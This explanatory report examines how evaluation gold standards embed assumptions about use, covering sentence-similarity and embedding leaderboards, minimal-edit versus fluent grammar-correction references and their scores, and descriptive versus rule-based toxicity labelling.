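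It is less clear which measure a developer should use instead. Reimers and colleagues propose choosing one to suit the application, and they recommend nDCG on the top results for finding the best match in a set. In their own experiment, however, the combined F-score predicted performance in that application better than nDCG did (0.61 against 0.34). The F-score for highly similar pairs correlated negatively with performance in all three applications, which is odd if those pairs matter most. The fixed cut-offs may explain this, since a system can order the pairs perfectly and still get a low F-score if its similarity scores are generally too low.

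The sentence pairs may also have been the wrong material, since they consist of single English sentences and two of the applications compare whole German articles. Yet systems that did well in one application generally did well in the others, even across the two languages, with correlations from 0.70 to 0.91. Someone who can't test a system in the intended application may therefore learn more from its results in another application than from its similarity score.

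Wang and colleagues provide better evidence that the top of the scale matters. They took the quarter of sentence pairs with the highest ratings, mixed the second sentence of each pair with about 25,000 others, and counted how often a model placed that sentence closest to its partner. Across 67 models, this count correlated at 0.46 to 0.89 with performance on eight classification tasks, such as judging whether a review is positive. Scores on the STS Benchmark correlated with performance on the same tasks at only 0.21 to 0.53. But none of the eight tasks was a search task.

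They also found that developers could raise the official score without making a model more useful. A statistical adjustment called whitening raised BERT's score on the STS Benchmark from 47.3 to 71.8, out of 100, but its accuracy in classifying film reviews fell from 85.2 to 80.2 per cent. Whitening mainly improved the scores of sentence pairs rated below 2.

### Judging translations and finding passages

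In *Why is sentence similarity benchmark not predictive of application-oriented task performance?*, Abe, Yokoi and colleagues (2022) compared two applications by testing 23 models on each, from simple word counts to neural networks. In one, the models scored how well machine translations conveyed the meaning by comparing them with human reference translations. In the other, they ranked 1,000 passages by how well each matched a search query.

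Scores on the STS Benchmark correlated at 0.83 with performance in passage search, but only at 0.40 with performance in judging translations. Sentence-BERT, which turns each sentence into one vector, scored 0.86 on the benchmark, while BERTScore, which matches the individual words of two sentences, scored 0.55. In judging translations, BERTScore did better, scoring 0.76 to Sentence-BERT's 0.66. A translation company that relied on the benchmark would have chosen the worse tool, though someone building a search engine would have got a fair idea of how the tools rank.

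Abe and colleagues suggest three causes:

- **Sentence length.** The benchmark sentences are mostly short. For translations, the correlation fell as the sentences got longer, but for search there was no such trend.
- **Vocabulary.** The benchmark lacks many of the words in the applications. In search, the correlation was 0.85 for the texts whose words it covered best and 0.67 for those it covered worst. For translations, coverage made no difference overall.
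- **Fineness of the scale.** Modern translations are mostly good, so a judge has to tell a good one from a slightly better one. Only the benchmark pairs rated above 3 ranked the models in much the same way as the translation task did.

Their examples make the third cause plausible. In one benchmark pair, both sentences report 17 confirmed cases in Basra, but only one mentions that the disease is cholera. The pair is rated 3.6, but omitting the cholera would be a serious mistake in a translation. In the translation data, "Fresh fruit was replaced with cheaper dried fruit" became "Fresh fruit is cheap dried fruit instead". This version got a low rating even though most of the words match.

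The 2017 contest had already produced a similar result. Cer and colleagues included two sets of Spanish–English sentence pairs, one based on photo captions and one on machine translations. The best entry scored 0.83 on the captions, but no entry scored above 0.34 on the translations. The translation pairs had an average rating of 4.0, compared with 2.2 for the contest overall, so the tools had to make much finer distinctions. Only one person rated them, which may also have lowered the scores.

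### Asking "similar in what way?"

Another remedy is to tell raters which aspect of the sentences to compare. Deshpande, Jimenez and colleagues (2023) did this in *C-STS*, a dataset of 18,908 ratings in which each sentence pair comes with a condition. For example, two sentences about women playing tennis get a 5 for "the sport being played" and a 1 for "the number of people".

They describe an ordinary similarity rating as a weighted average:

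overall similarity = w₁ × similarity in aspect 1 + w₂ × similarity in aspect 2 + …

The weights add up to 1, and each rater chooses them without writing them down. If a rater gives the sport a weight of 0.75 and the number of people 0.25, the tennis pair gets 0.75 × 5 + 0.25 × 1 = 4. With the weights reversed, it gets 2. The weights depend on what someone wants the comparison for, so the rating depends on the use case.

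SimCSE, one of the best models on the STS Benchmark with a correlation of 88.1 (× 100), scored 1.9 on the new dataset without further training. The score is low partly because each pair of sentences appears once with a condition that makes them similar and once with one that makes them dissimilar, so a model that ignores the condition can't do much better than chance. After training on the new data, SimCSE scored 47.5. GPT-4, then the leading language model, scored 43.6.

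Naming the aspect to compare left other choices open. When Tu, Xu and colleagues (2024) rated 2,834 of the conditional items again for *Linguistically Conditioned Semantic Textual Similarity*, 55 per cent of the ratings changed, although the 2016 contest page, SemEval's *Task 1*, had called judging similarity "trivial for humans". Some of the original ratings were plain mistakes. Others depended on a rule that nobody had set, such as whether two people and three people are similar in number. The numbers are similar for a restaurant that has to find a table, but not for someone who wants a photograph of a couple. Tu and colleagues decided to treat numbers as either equal or unequal, with a 3 for doubtful cases.

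Zhang, Zhou and Bollegala (2025) adopted that rule in *Annotating Training Data for Conditional Semantic Textual Similarity Measurement*. They had GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet re-rate the training data and averaged the results with the human ratings. To check the new ratings, they reviewed 300 items by hand and judged 23 per cent of the original human ratings inaccurate. A model trained on the new ratings scored 73.9, compared with about 69 for the same model trained on the old ones.

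### Leaderboards that average many tasks

Developers also responded by testing models on many applications at once. The best-known collection of such tests is *MTEB*, the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (Muennighoff, Tazi and colleagues, 2022). It tests embedding models, like those in Ranjan's comparison, on 58 datasets for eight kinds of task, including similarity, clustering, classification and retrieval (finding the right documents for a query). A public leaderboard ranks the models.

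Comparing ST5 and GTR, two families of models in the first results, is close to a controlled experiment because they have the same underlying design and differ only in their fine-tuning data. ST5 was fine-tuned on data suited to similarity, and GTR on data suited to search. The table compares some of these models with two others.

| Model | Trained mainly for | Similarity | Retrieval | Average of 56 English datasets |
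|---|---|---|---|---|
| ST5-XXL | similarity | 82.63 | 42.24 | 59.51 |
| GTR-XXL | search | 78.38 | 48.48 | 58.97 |
| SGPT-5.8B-msmarco | search | 78.10 | 50.25 | 58.81 |
| GTR-Base | search | 77.07 | 44.67 | 56.19 |
| OpenAI Ada Similarity | similarity | 78.60 | 18.36 | 49.52 |

ST5-XXL has the best average of all 31 models in the English results, but it ranks only eleventh in retrieval, where even GTR-Base, the smallest GTR model, does better. OpenAI's model has a respectable similarity score but is nearly useless for search, though OpenAI offered a separate version for that purpose.

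The published scores also allow a rough test of how well the average predicts retrieval. Across all 31 models, the two rankings agree closely (rho = 0.91), partly because 15 of the 56 datasets in the average are themselves retrieval datasets. The similarity and retrieval rankings agree much less closely (rho = 0.41). Abe and colleagues found a rho of 0.83 with a different set of models, fewer of which had been trained specially for search.

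Buyers, however, usually choose among the top models. Among the ten models with the best averages, the correlation with retrieval scores is only 0.42 for the average and −0.65 for similarity scores. Selecting models by their average lowers the similarity correlation, because a model that is weak at one task must be strong at another to make the list, but buyers who start from the top of a leaderboard select models the same way. The average is useful for ruling out poor models but much less useful for picking the best one for search.

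The average also depends on how much each kind of task counts. According to *Bagging-Based Model Merging for Robust General Text Embeddings* (2026), the current English version of MTEB reports two averages, one over all datasets and one that gives each kind of task the same weight. In the 2022 results, weighting each kind of task equally would move SGPT-5.8B-msmarco, the best model for retrieval, from third place to eighth. Summarisation, which has one dataset, would count as much as retrieval, which has 15. Neither weighting is likely to match how a particular company uses its models.

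Enevoldsen, Chung and colleagues (2025) have since expanded the collection in *MMTEB* to more than 500 tasks in over 250 languages. Running them all would take too long, so they built smaller benchmarks that leave out tasks whose results they could predict from the others. The main multilingual benchmark also leaves out specialised datasets, such as those for searching program code, so its average gives little information about how well a tool searches code. Separate benchmarks cover code, long documents and particular regions, and companies can build their own with the researchers' software.

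Small differences in leaderboard rank may mean nothing. *MTEB-BR* (2026), a benchmark for Brazilian Portuguese, ranks 93 models by their average on 22 tasks. It also repeatedly draws random samples from the tasks and counts one model as better than another only if it wins in over 95 per cent of the samples. This test separates 79 per cent of all pairs of models, but only about 3 per cent of neighbours in the ranking. It cannot separate the models at the very top, so a slightly different choice of tasks could have produced a different winner.

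Some newer benchmarks test only retrieval, including RTEB, which covers specialised fields such as law, finance and healthcare. In *Choosing a Text Embedding Model*, Baidya (2026) advises against choosing by an overall score and compares several models on English search tasks. The best, a commercial model, had an nDCG of 0.638 for the top ten results. Two models trained for sentence similarity, LaBSE and mMPNet, did much worse, despite competitive scores on similarity benchmarks. Both are several years old, so the result doesn't show that the newest models have the same weakness.

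Even the best retrieval score leaves out speed and price, which may matter to a buyer. The top-scoring model in Baidya's comparison took 7 to 14 times as long per query as the free alternatives, and each query cost money. How a company splits its documents also matters, because every model in the comparison did very badly when the pieces were shorter than about 16 tokens (words or parts of words).

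### Relevant passages and useful ones

Retrieval benchmarks usually use relevance labels, which record whether a document matches a query. These labels suit a person who will read the results. But many chatbots now use retrieval-augmented generation, in which they search for passages and then write an answer from them. *Distilling a Small Utility-Based Passage Selector to Enhance Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) points out that developers still mainly optimise the search step for relevance, although the whole system is meant to give correct answers.

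*LLM-Specific Utility for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) defines how useful a passage is to a particular model:

usefulness = accuracy with the passage − accuracy without any passage

For a single question, accuracy is either 0 or 1. If a model answers wrongly on its own but correctly with the passage, the passage's usefulness is 1. A stronger model may answer correctly without the passage, whose usefulness is then 0, however relevant it is. If the passage changes a model's answer from right to wrong, its usefulness is −1, though it may well be on the right topic.

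Usefulness labels therefore apply to only one model. A company that replaces its chatbot's language model may need new usefulness labels, but it can keep its relevance labels. The formula also tests each passage separately. If a question requires one passage that names a company's founder and another that gives the founder's birthplace, each passage may not help by itself, and the formula would then label both useless.

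This measure, too, suits some uses better than others. It counts an answer as correct if the expected words appear anywhere in it, which is reasonable for a quiz. But a lawyer who has to cite a source needs the passage even when the model can answer correctly without it, and in that case the formula gives the passage a usefulness of zero.

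## Grammar correction by small edits or by rewriting

Some people use a grammar checker to learn what they got wrong, and others just want text they can send. *Reassessing the Goals of Grammatical Error Correction* (Sakaguchi, Napoles and colleagues, 2016) gives the example "From this scope, social media has shorten our distance." A teacher could change *shorten* to *shortened* and leave the rest, and the student would see which rule they had broken. But the sentence would still sound odd to a native speaker, who might write "From this perspective, social media has shortened the distance between us." That version is better for publication, but it doesn't show the student which changes fixed mistakes and which only improved the style.

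### Two kinds of reference answer

The reference answers in the gold standards CoNLL-2014 and BEA-2019 change the original text as little as possible. For CoNLL-2014, described in *The CoNLL-2014 Shared Task on Grammatical Error Correction* (Ng, Wu and colleagues, 2014), 25 students at the National University of Singapore wrote 50 essays containing 1,312 sentences. A lecturer and a freelance linguist independently marked the errors and sorted them into 28 types. According to Sakaguchi and colleagues, the annotation scheme required each correction to cover the smallest possible stretch of text. Even so, one annotator made 2,397 corrections and the other 3,331.

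Bryant, Felice and colleagues wanted a wider range of writers for *The BEA-2019 Shared Task on Grammatical Error Correction*. Their test set has 4,477 sentences by 334 people, most of them users of Write & Improve, a website that gives learners feedback on their English. The rest are British and American undergraduates.

For JFLEG, Napoles, Sakaguchi and Tetreault (2017) took about 1,500 sentences from an English proficiency exam and had four online workers in the United States correct each one. The workers could rewrite a sentence freely to make it sound native. Tetreault worked at Grammarly, which sells a writing assistant. According to Grammarly's *Paving the Way for Human Level Sentence Corrections*, about a hundred people passed the screening test, fifty got the job, and nobody asked them to sort errors into categories.

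### How F0.5 scores a correction

The usual score for CoNLL-2014 and BEA-2019 is F0.5, which combines precision (the share of the tool's edits that match the gold edits) and recall (the share of the gold edits that the tool made).

F0.5 = 1.25 × precision × recall / (0.25 × precision + recall)

The formula gives precision more weight than recall, whereas the 2013 contest used F1, which weights them equally. Ng and colleagues explain that users will accept a grammar checker only if its suggestions are nearly always right, so a missed error is less serious than a wrong correction. This weighting is sensible, but the scorer counts every edit that isn't in the gold answer as wrong.

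Suppose a learner writes "He go to school by feet every days", and the gold answer has three edits: *go* to *goes*, *feet* to *foot* and *days* to *day*.

| Tool's sentence | Matching edits | Precision | Recall | F0.5 | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| He goes to school by foot every days | 2 of 2 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.91 | 0.80 |
| He goes to school on foot every day | 3 of 4 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
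| He walks to school every day | 1 of 3 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

The first sentence has the best F0.5, although it is the only one that still contains a mistake. The second has no mistakes but loses marks for changing *by* to *on*. (If the scorer counts *by feet* to *on foot* as a single edit, the second sentence gets only 0.67.) F1 would have ranked the second sentence highest. Many readers would prefer the third, which scores worst on both measures because only its change from *days* to *day* matches.

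JFLEG uses another score, GLEU, which compares short runs of words in the tool's sentence with those in the reference answers. GLEU also subtracts marks for wording that the tool kept but the reference writer changed. If the reference were "He walks to school every day", a tool that kept *school by* would lose marks, and the careful small edits would score worse than the rewrite.

### The argument for fluency

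Sakaguchi and colleagues object that the purpose of grammar correction had changed while the gold standards had stayed the same. Early projects targeted particular mistakes, such as wrong prepositions, to give learners feedback, so it made sense to label each error by type. In 2014 the contest organisers asked for whole sentences with every kind of error corrected, including errors of style, but kept the old annotation method. Sakaguchi and colleagues see the use case of whole-sentence correction as rewriting "as a proofreader would".

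To test what readers prefer, they collected new corrections of the CoNLL-2014 sentences. One set of instructions asked for the fewest changes that would make each sentence grammatical. The other asked for whatever changes would make each sentence read as if a native speaker had written it. Experts and online workers each made corrections under both sets of instructions. Other online workers then ranked the corrections of 300 sentences by how grammatical they were and how well they kept the original meaning. A statistical model turned the rankings into scores, and only the differences between scores are meaningful.

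| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Experts' rewrites | 1.16 |
| Online workers' rewrites | 0.98 |
| Original CoNLL-2014 correction | 0.54 |
| Experts' small edits | 0.27 |
| Online workers' small edits | −0.02 |
| Uncorrected sentence | −2.93 |

The raters clearly preferred the rewrites, but the experts' small edits closed more than three-quarters of the gap between the uncorrected sentences and the best rewrites. The raters' preference is good evidence about readers, but they were people in the United States judging finished sentences, so it is poor evidence about what helps a student.

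Rewrites have a practical drawback as reference answers, because a sentence can be rewritten in so many ways. Two experts making small edits produced the same sentence 39 per cent of the time, compared with only 15 per cent for two experts rewriting for fluency. Some of the online workers also went far beyond the original. A student had written that a family "may feel hurt" on learning of a genetic disorder, and one worker's rewrite said that relatives might be concerned about the family's reputation and ended with the phrase "familial genetic defectiveness".

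Even so, the fluent references worked well for ranking tools. Sakaguchi and colleagues compared several scoring methods with an expert ranking of 12 systems from the 2014 contest. GLEU with two expert rewrites per sentence correlated with that ranking at a rho of 0.82, compared with 0.73 for the contest's own scorer and references. This advantage is modest given only 12 systems, and GLEU with the experts' small edits reached 0.79.

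### The case for small edits

Sakaguchi and colleagues accept that labelled errors can help students correct particular mistakes, but believe learners ultimately want to sound fluent. A teacher could agree with that aim and still prefer small edits while students are learning. If a student writes "by feet" and the sentence is corrected to "He walks to school every day", the student gets a good sentence but doesn't learn to say "by foot".

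*Clause Encounters of the Third Kind* (2026), a paper on whether language models can replace language teachers, describes learning as making errors and learning from them. Learners who let a model write for them can hand in polished text without testing their own ideas about how the language works. *Accurate but Natural?* (2026), which examines the writing of 120 Japanese schoolchildren, warns that a model may rewrite more than necessary and lose the structure the learner chose. It also describes fluent rewriting as a way to help learners get from correct English to natural English. A teacher might therefore want small edits and fluent rewriting at different stages.

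### What happened with the language models of 2023

When ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out, researchers tested them on both kinds of gold standard. *Is ChatGPT a Highly Fluent Grammatical Error Correction System?* (Fang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) compared ChatGPT with programs trained specially for correction, including T5 large. *Analyzing the Performance of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in Grammatical Error Correction* (Coyne, Sakaguchi and colleagues, 2023) tested an older GPT-3.5 model and GPT-4.

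| System | BEA-2019 (F0.5 × 100) | JFLEG (GLEU × 100) |
|---|---|---|
| T5 large | 72.0 | 62.8 |
| ChatGPT, with three examples | 37.9 | 63.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 49.7 | 63.4 |
| GPT-4 | 52.8 | 65.0 |
| Human correction | – | 62.4 |

GPT-4 scored far below T5 on BEA-2019, but on JFLEG it scored above people and had the highest score anyone had reported. A school that looked only at BEA-2019 and a company that looked only at JFLEG would therefore have reached very different conclusions about how well GPT-4 corrects English.

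Coyne and colleagues also had online workers rate corrections of 100 BEA-2019 sentences. GPT-4 and a specialised program had nearly the same F0.5, at 38.0 and 39.1. But on a scale from 0 to 1, the raters gave GPT-4 0.79, the gold answers 0.71 and the specialised program 0.57. One learner had written "a trip that I have recently been to and the place is Agra". The gold answer kept this structure and changed a few words, and its average rating was 3.66 out of 10. GPT-4 wrote "This reminds me of a recent trip I took to Agra", and all three raters gave it a 10.

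These ratings also reflect a particular use, because raters were told to look for sentences that kept the meaning and sounded fluent and natural, which is what a writer wants. Coyne and colleagues also chose their prompt by its score on JFLEG, so in effect they tuned the models for rewriting before testing them on small edits. They point out that small edits may be easier for a learner to understand, but they didn't test this.

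The raters sometimes rewarded guesses. Given the fragment "If the film doesn't arrive on time, it immediately", GPT-3.5 added "will be cancelled" and got 9.66, while GPT-4 added "will be shown" and got 4. The fragment doesn't show what the writer meant, so a teacher would probably have asked.

Fang and colleagues told ChatGPT to keep the original sentence structure as far as possible. Three postgraduates compared its corrections of 150 CoNLL-2014 sentences with those of three other programs. They judged ChatGPT's sentences the most fluent and found the fewest missed errors in them, but they also found the most unnecessary changes, despite the instruction.

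### Asking current models for small edits

Karpo and Chernodub (2026), in *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections*, tested much stronger models. Their plain prompt, adapted from Coyne's, is only a request for a corrected version of the sentence. With this prompt, Gemini 3.1-Pro scored about 56.5 on BEA-2019, less than four points above GPT-4's score three years earlier. Gemini 3.1-Pro is a far better model, so lack of skill can hardly explain its low score.

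A more detailed prompt made a large difference. It asked for small edits, listed 25 types of error the model could correct, and included eight examples. Karpo and Chernodub also sent the sentences in batches to save time and money, and found that most models make fewer changes when they get many sentences at once. They then had Claude Opus 4.6 revise the prompts for each family of models, and kept only revisions that raised the F0.5 on BEA-2019's development set, a separate set of sentences for tuning tools. The table gives F0.5 scores (× 100) on CoNLL-2014.

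| Model | Plain prompt | Small-edit prompt | Revised prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 48.2 | 64.0 | 65.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 60.8 | 66.0 | 65.8 |
| Gemini 3.1-Pro | 48.3 | 62.6 | 67.1 |

On BEA-2019, Gemini 3.1-Pro scored 78.32 with the revised prompt. The best single model trained specifically for the task scored 78.70, so prompting has practically closed the gap. On CoNLL-2014, the best such model scored 70.3 and is still about three points ahead. Small-edit instructions help in other languages too. In *How Far Can Prompting Go for Minimal-Edit Ukrainian Grammatical Error Correction?* (2026), these instructions combined with examples raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 49.7 to 63.7.

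Some of the gain from revising the prompts probably comes from matching the habits of BEA-2019's annotators. The revised prompt for the Claude models added detailed rules about commas. Punctuation makes up 17 to 19 per cent of the edits in BEA-2019 but about 5 per cent of those in CoNLL-2014's training essays. This difference may be why the revised prompt slightly lowered Claude's scores on CoNLL-2014.

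The change also has a drawback for writers. Gemini 3.1-Pro left 34 per cent of sentences unchanged when it got them one at a time, and 50 per cent when it got them in batches of 120. An automatic measure of fluency fell almost steadily as the batches grew. Karpo and Chernodub didn't test their prompts on JFLEG or ask people to rate the results, so it's unknown how much writers lose.

Goto, Sakai and Watanabe (2026), in *Edit-level Majority Voting Mitigates Over-Correction in LLM-based Grammatical Error Correction*, found a way to adjust how much of a sentence a model changes. They had a model correct each sentence eight times and kept only the edits that appeared in at least a set number of the versions. Most versions will change *go* to *goes*, because there are few ways to fix that error, but a change of style is likely to differ between versions. For each gold standard, they chose the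 number that gave the best score on its development set.

| Model | Minimum for BEA-2019 | Minimum for JFLEG |
|---|---|---|
| gemma-2-9b | 8 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 7 of 8 | 1 of 8 |

With Qwen3-8B, a developer who tuned the tool on BEA-2019 would keep only the edits that appeared in at least seven versions, while one who tuned it on JFLEG would keep every edit that appeared in any version. The choice of gold standard therefore determines whether users of the same model get a tool that corrects cautiously or one that edits freely.

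### Adding more reference answers

The most direct remedy for unfair marking is to collect several reference answers per sentence and score the tool against the one it matches best. CoNLL-2014 has two, and BEA-2019 has five for its test set but only one for its development set. With nearly the same prompt, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 59.3 on the development set and 75.1 on the test set. The sentences come from the same sources, so most of the difference is probably due to the extra references.

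Other researchers had collected eight more sets of corrections for CoNLL-2014. When Fang and colleagues scored ChatGPT against all ten sets, its F0.5 rose from 53.2 to 71.7, close to the 72.6 that one human annotator gets against the other nine. T5 large rose from 66.8 to 81.2, well above the human figure. The ten annotators all followed the same error-marking scheme, so their corrections still reflect the assumption that the user wants errors marked. An eleventh annotator using that scheme might well write "on foot", but is unlikely to write "He walks to school".

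Labib, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of LLMs for Grammatical Error Correction*, estimated how often a single reference penalises a valid alternative. They trained GPT-4o on BEA-2019's small edits and looked at 1,730 corrections that differed from the gold answers. Two other language models judged which correction was better, and people decided the cases where the two disagreed. The judges preferred GPT-4o's correction in 36 per cent of cases and the gold answer in 26 per cent, and found them equally valid in 38 per cent. About three-quarters of GPT-4o's differing corrections were therefore judged at least as good as the gold answer, though the exact share is uncertain because the judging models agreed with human experts only 82 per cent of the time. Even a tool trained to make the same kind of small edits as the gold standard can lose many marks unfairly.

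*JELV* (2025) proposes a cheaper way to get more references, in which an automatic judge decides which new edits are valid. The purpose these references serve then depends on which edits the judge's builders trained it to accept.

Four references per sentence may be enough for rewriting. Sakaguchi and colleagues collected ten rewrites of each of 20 sentences and found that GLEU scores levelled off after about four, which is how many JFLEG has for each sentence.

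### Rating edits and sentences separately

Researchers also need human ratings to check the scoring methods themselves. In *Revisiting Meta-evaluation for Grammatical Error Correction*, Kobayashi, Mita and Komachi (2024) collected two sets of ratings for the same corrections, which were made by 12 programs and by people. One set covers individual edits, which is close to what a learner needs, and the other covers whole corrected sentences, which suits a writer. A developer can then choose a scoring method that agrees with the ratings for the intended use. But all the sentences come from CoNLL-2014, so they cover only students' essays on genetic testing and social media.

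*Large Language Models Are State-of-the-Art Evaluator for Grammatical Error Correction* (2024) and *Rethinking Evaluation Metrics for Grammatical Error Correction* (2025) both check scoring methods against the two kinds of rating, once with the most fluent rewrites and once without them. The second check leaves out GPT-3.5's output, so a good result there doesn't show that a scoring method can judge a tool that rewrites freely.

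### Scoring without reference answers

Some scores, such as the Scribendi score, need no reference answer. Scribendi uses a language model to estimate how natural the corrected sentence is, and also checks that it remains similar to the original. It can't penalise "on foot" for differing from a gold answer, but it favours fluency. In Labib's experiment, GPT-4o's Scribendi score fell from 0.68 to 0.52 after training on small edits, while its F0.5 rose from 0.46 to 0.66. Someone using the Scribendi score to choose a tool for a classroom would have wrongly picked the version without that training.

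Labib and colleagues suggest that the score penalises extensive corrections. That is hard to reconcile with Karpo and Chernodub's results, in which the same score fell as the models made fewer changes. IMPARA, a score that uses no references, is biased towards small edits, according to Labib and colleagues, so removing references doesn't make a score neutral between the two purposes.

*Scoring Edit Impact in Grammatical Error Correction via Embedded Association Graphs* (2026) ranks the edits within a sentence by leaving out one edit at a time and measuring how much less fluent the sentence becomes. This ranking would help a writer who has time to check only the most important changes. A teacher who is teaching prepositions might want corrections to *by* and *on* ranked first, even if they have little effect on fluency.

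The organisers of MultiGEC-2025, a multilingual contest, ran separate tracks for small edits and for fluency, so each team had to decide which kind of correction it was making. The two are hard to separate in practice. *Introducing OmniGEC* (2025) describes training data made by prompting a model for small edits. Human checkers found that 7 to 9 per cent of the examples also had fluency changes.

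## Toxicity labels and the enforcement of rules

Websites use software to find toxic or hateful messages, and developers test that software on messages that people have labelled. The label "hateful" may mean that a reader found the message hateful, or that the message breaks a written rule against hate speech. A researcher studying how people react to online abuse needs the first kind of label, and a company enforcing its own rules needs the second. Many datasets don't make clear which kind they contain.

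### Personal reactions and written rules

In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2021), Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues call the two approaches descriptive and prescriptive annotation. In descriptive annotation, raters give their own opinions. Their labels can show which groups object to which comments. Earlier work had found, for example, that young adults and people who identify as LGBTQ+ are more likely than others to rate comments as toxic. In prescriptive annotation, the builder sets out one view in written guidelines, and raters apply it whether or not they share it. These labels suit a company that wants software to enforce its policy. Facebook's moderators had 300 pages of such guidelines, which a whistleblower leaked in 2021.

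When raters disagree about how to apply written guidelines, either someone has made a mistake or the guidelines are unclear, and the builder can fix either problem. But when raters give their own opinions, they may disagree because they hold different views, and the labels don't show which disagreements are mistakes.

To compare the approaches, Röttger and colleagues had 60 online workers in Britain label 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. Earlier raters had split two to one on every post. The researchers divided the workers into three groups of 20:

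- The descriptive group answered the question "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?"
- The prescriptive group answered "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" and had detailed guidelines.
- The control group answered the same question as the prescriptive group, but had only a short definition, which was that hate speech is abusive and targets a protected group or its members.

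| Group | Average agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | 73.90% | 0.20 |
| Prescriptive | 93.72% | 0.78 |
| Control | 72.50% | 0.15 |

The descriptive group's 74 per cent agreement is only slightly above the roughly 67 per cent expected by chance. The control group did no better, and its members disagreed about much the same posts. A builder who gives raters only a short definition may therefore be collecting personal opinions without realising it.

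All three figures would probably be higher for ordinary posts, since the researchers chose posts that had already divided people.

Röttger and colleagues also reviewed 11 English datasets of hate speech and other abuse. Three were clearly descriptive, two were clearly prescriptive, four leaned toward one or the other, and two fitted neither category. For one of the last two, Talat and Hovy gave raters 11 criteria, but one was support for a "problematic" hashtag, so each rater had to decide which hashtags were problematic.

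### The same label with different definitions

Developers often train software on one dataset and test it on another, or combine several. This works only if the labels mean the same thing in each dataset. In *Toxic, Hateful, Offensive or Abusive?*, Fortuna, Soler-Company and Wanner (2020) compared six public datasets, four of which have a label for hate speech. They concluded that most public toxicity datasets are incompatible because their builders define equivalent concepts differently.

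| Dataset | What counts as hate speech |
|---|---|
| Talat and Hovy | Any of 11 criteria, including a slur or criticism of a minority without a well-founded argument |
| Davidson | Hatred of a group, or an intention to humiliate or insult its members; other offensive language has its own label |
| HatEval | Disparaging a person or group for a characteristic such as race or religion; covers only immigrants and women |
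| Kaggle | No definition found |

The meaning of the label "aggression" also varies between datasets. In HatEval, a message can be labelled aggressive only if it is also hate speech. Another dataset, TRAC, includes any kind of aggression, even when it is expressed as satire or insincere politeness. A TRAC rater could label "Lovely singing, do you take requests for silence?" aggressive, but a HatEval rater could not, because it isn't hate speech.

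Labels can also be inconsistent within a dataset. In the Kaggle data, a collection of Wikipedia comments that developers used in a public contest, insults and threats are supposed to be types of toxicity. Yet 301 comments are labelled "insult" and 22 "threat" without also being labelled "toxic". These are few among nearly 160,000 comments, but a tool that follows the stated scheme will lose marks on them.

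Fortuna and colleagues also tested Perspective, a toxicity detector from Google's Jigsaw unit, and found that its performance varied with the category and the dataset. A low score could mean that Perspective works badly, or that the raters were looking for something other than what it detects. Scores also depend on how the messages were chosen. Davidson's team started from a list of hateful words, so about 83 per cent of their tweets are hateful or offensive, whereas 10 per cent of the Kaggle comments are abusive in some way. Software that flagged every message would be right about 83 per cent of the time on the first dataset and 10 per cent on the second.

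### Asking about facts and asking about violations

Two logically equivalent questions about the same rule can produce different labels. Suppose a forum bans obscene language. A dataset builder could ask raters whether each comment contains obscene language and count every "yes" as a violation, or show raters the rule and ask whether the comment breaks it.

In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) found that people label an item differently when asked whether it has certain features than when asked whether it breaks a rule banning those features. They wrote four sets of rules, each banning three features, and collected 2,000 photos or comments for each set. The rules covered clothes in an office or school, school meals, dogs in a block of flats, and comments in an online forum. The forum rules banned threats, obscene language and negative remarks about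 characteristics such as race or religion.

The study had 3,373 participants, and 20 people labelled each item under each condition. In the factual condition, participants did not see the rule. They said whether each of the three features was present, and the researchers counted a violation if any feature was present. In the other condition, participants saw the rule, judged whether the item broke it, and then gave their reasons.

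People found fewer violations when they judged the rule directly. The average share of raters whose answers indicated a violation was 15 to 20 percentage points lower for meals and dogs, and less than 8 points lower for clothes and comments. The difference was statistically significant for 37.8 per cent of the meals.

The evidence for comments is weaker. Only 3.5 per cent of them showed a significant difference, and a test at the usual 0.05 level could flag up to about 5 per cent by chance. The average difference over all 2,000 comments is still too consistent to be chance, but the results don't identify many individual comments that people would judge differently.

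Raters in the factual condition may have answered differently because they didn't know what their answers were for. The researchers tested this by telling another group the purpose, which for comments was to decide whether they were respectful. The difference remained, and the share of comments with a significant difference rose to about 10 per cent. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when judging a violation because a wrong verdict could harm someone, while a wrong factual answer only misdescribes the item. They didn't test this explanation.

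The researchers trained some models on the factual labels and others on the rule judgements, then tested both against rule judgements on new items. For all four sets of rules, the models trained on factual labels were less accurate and wrongly reported more violations. Their accuracy fell by about as much as it does when 20 to 40 per cent of the training labels are corrupted. For comments, training a small language model on rule judgements instead of factual labels raised accuracy by 5.5 per cent, while switching to a larger model still trained on factual labels raised it by only 2.1 per cent. However, the comment results varied a good deal between training runs, and the difference wasn't significant in every test.

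Balagopalan and colleagues count both of Röttger's approaches as factual, including the prescriptive one. In their view, asking whether a post meets the criteria for hate speech is asking what the post is, not whether its author has broken a platform's rules. Neither team compared these two questions directly, so it isn't clear how much the difference in wording matters. A forum can avoid the problem by asking its raters the question its moderators will have to answer.

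### How a majority vote can hide a minority

Suppose a town's online forum bans posts that demean disabled people. Ten raters, two of whom use wheelchairs, label 100 posts. Ten of the posts contain open insults, and all the raters object to them. Another ten mention "the blue-badge brigade", a reference to the British parking permit for disabled people. The two wheelchair users know the phrase as a taunt, but the other eight raters take it for a harmless joke. Nobody objects to the remaining 80 posts.

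By majority vote, only the ten open insults break the rule. The forum then tests two tools.

| Tool | Posts flagged | Accuracy by majority label | Demeaning posts found, according to the wheelchair users |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, which flags only open insults | 10 | 100% | 10 of 20 |
| B, which also flags the taunt | 20 | 90% | 20 of 20 |

The forum would choose tool A, even though it misses half of the posts that demean the people the rule is meant to protect. Nobody could discover this from the majority labels alone, because the ten taunts have the same label as the 80 harmless posts.

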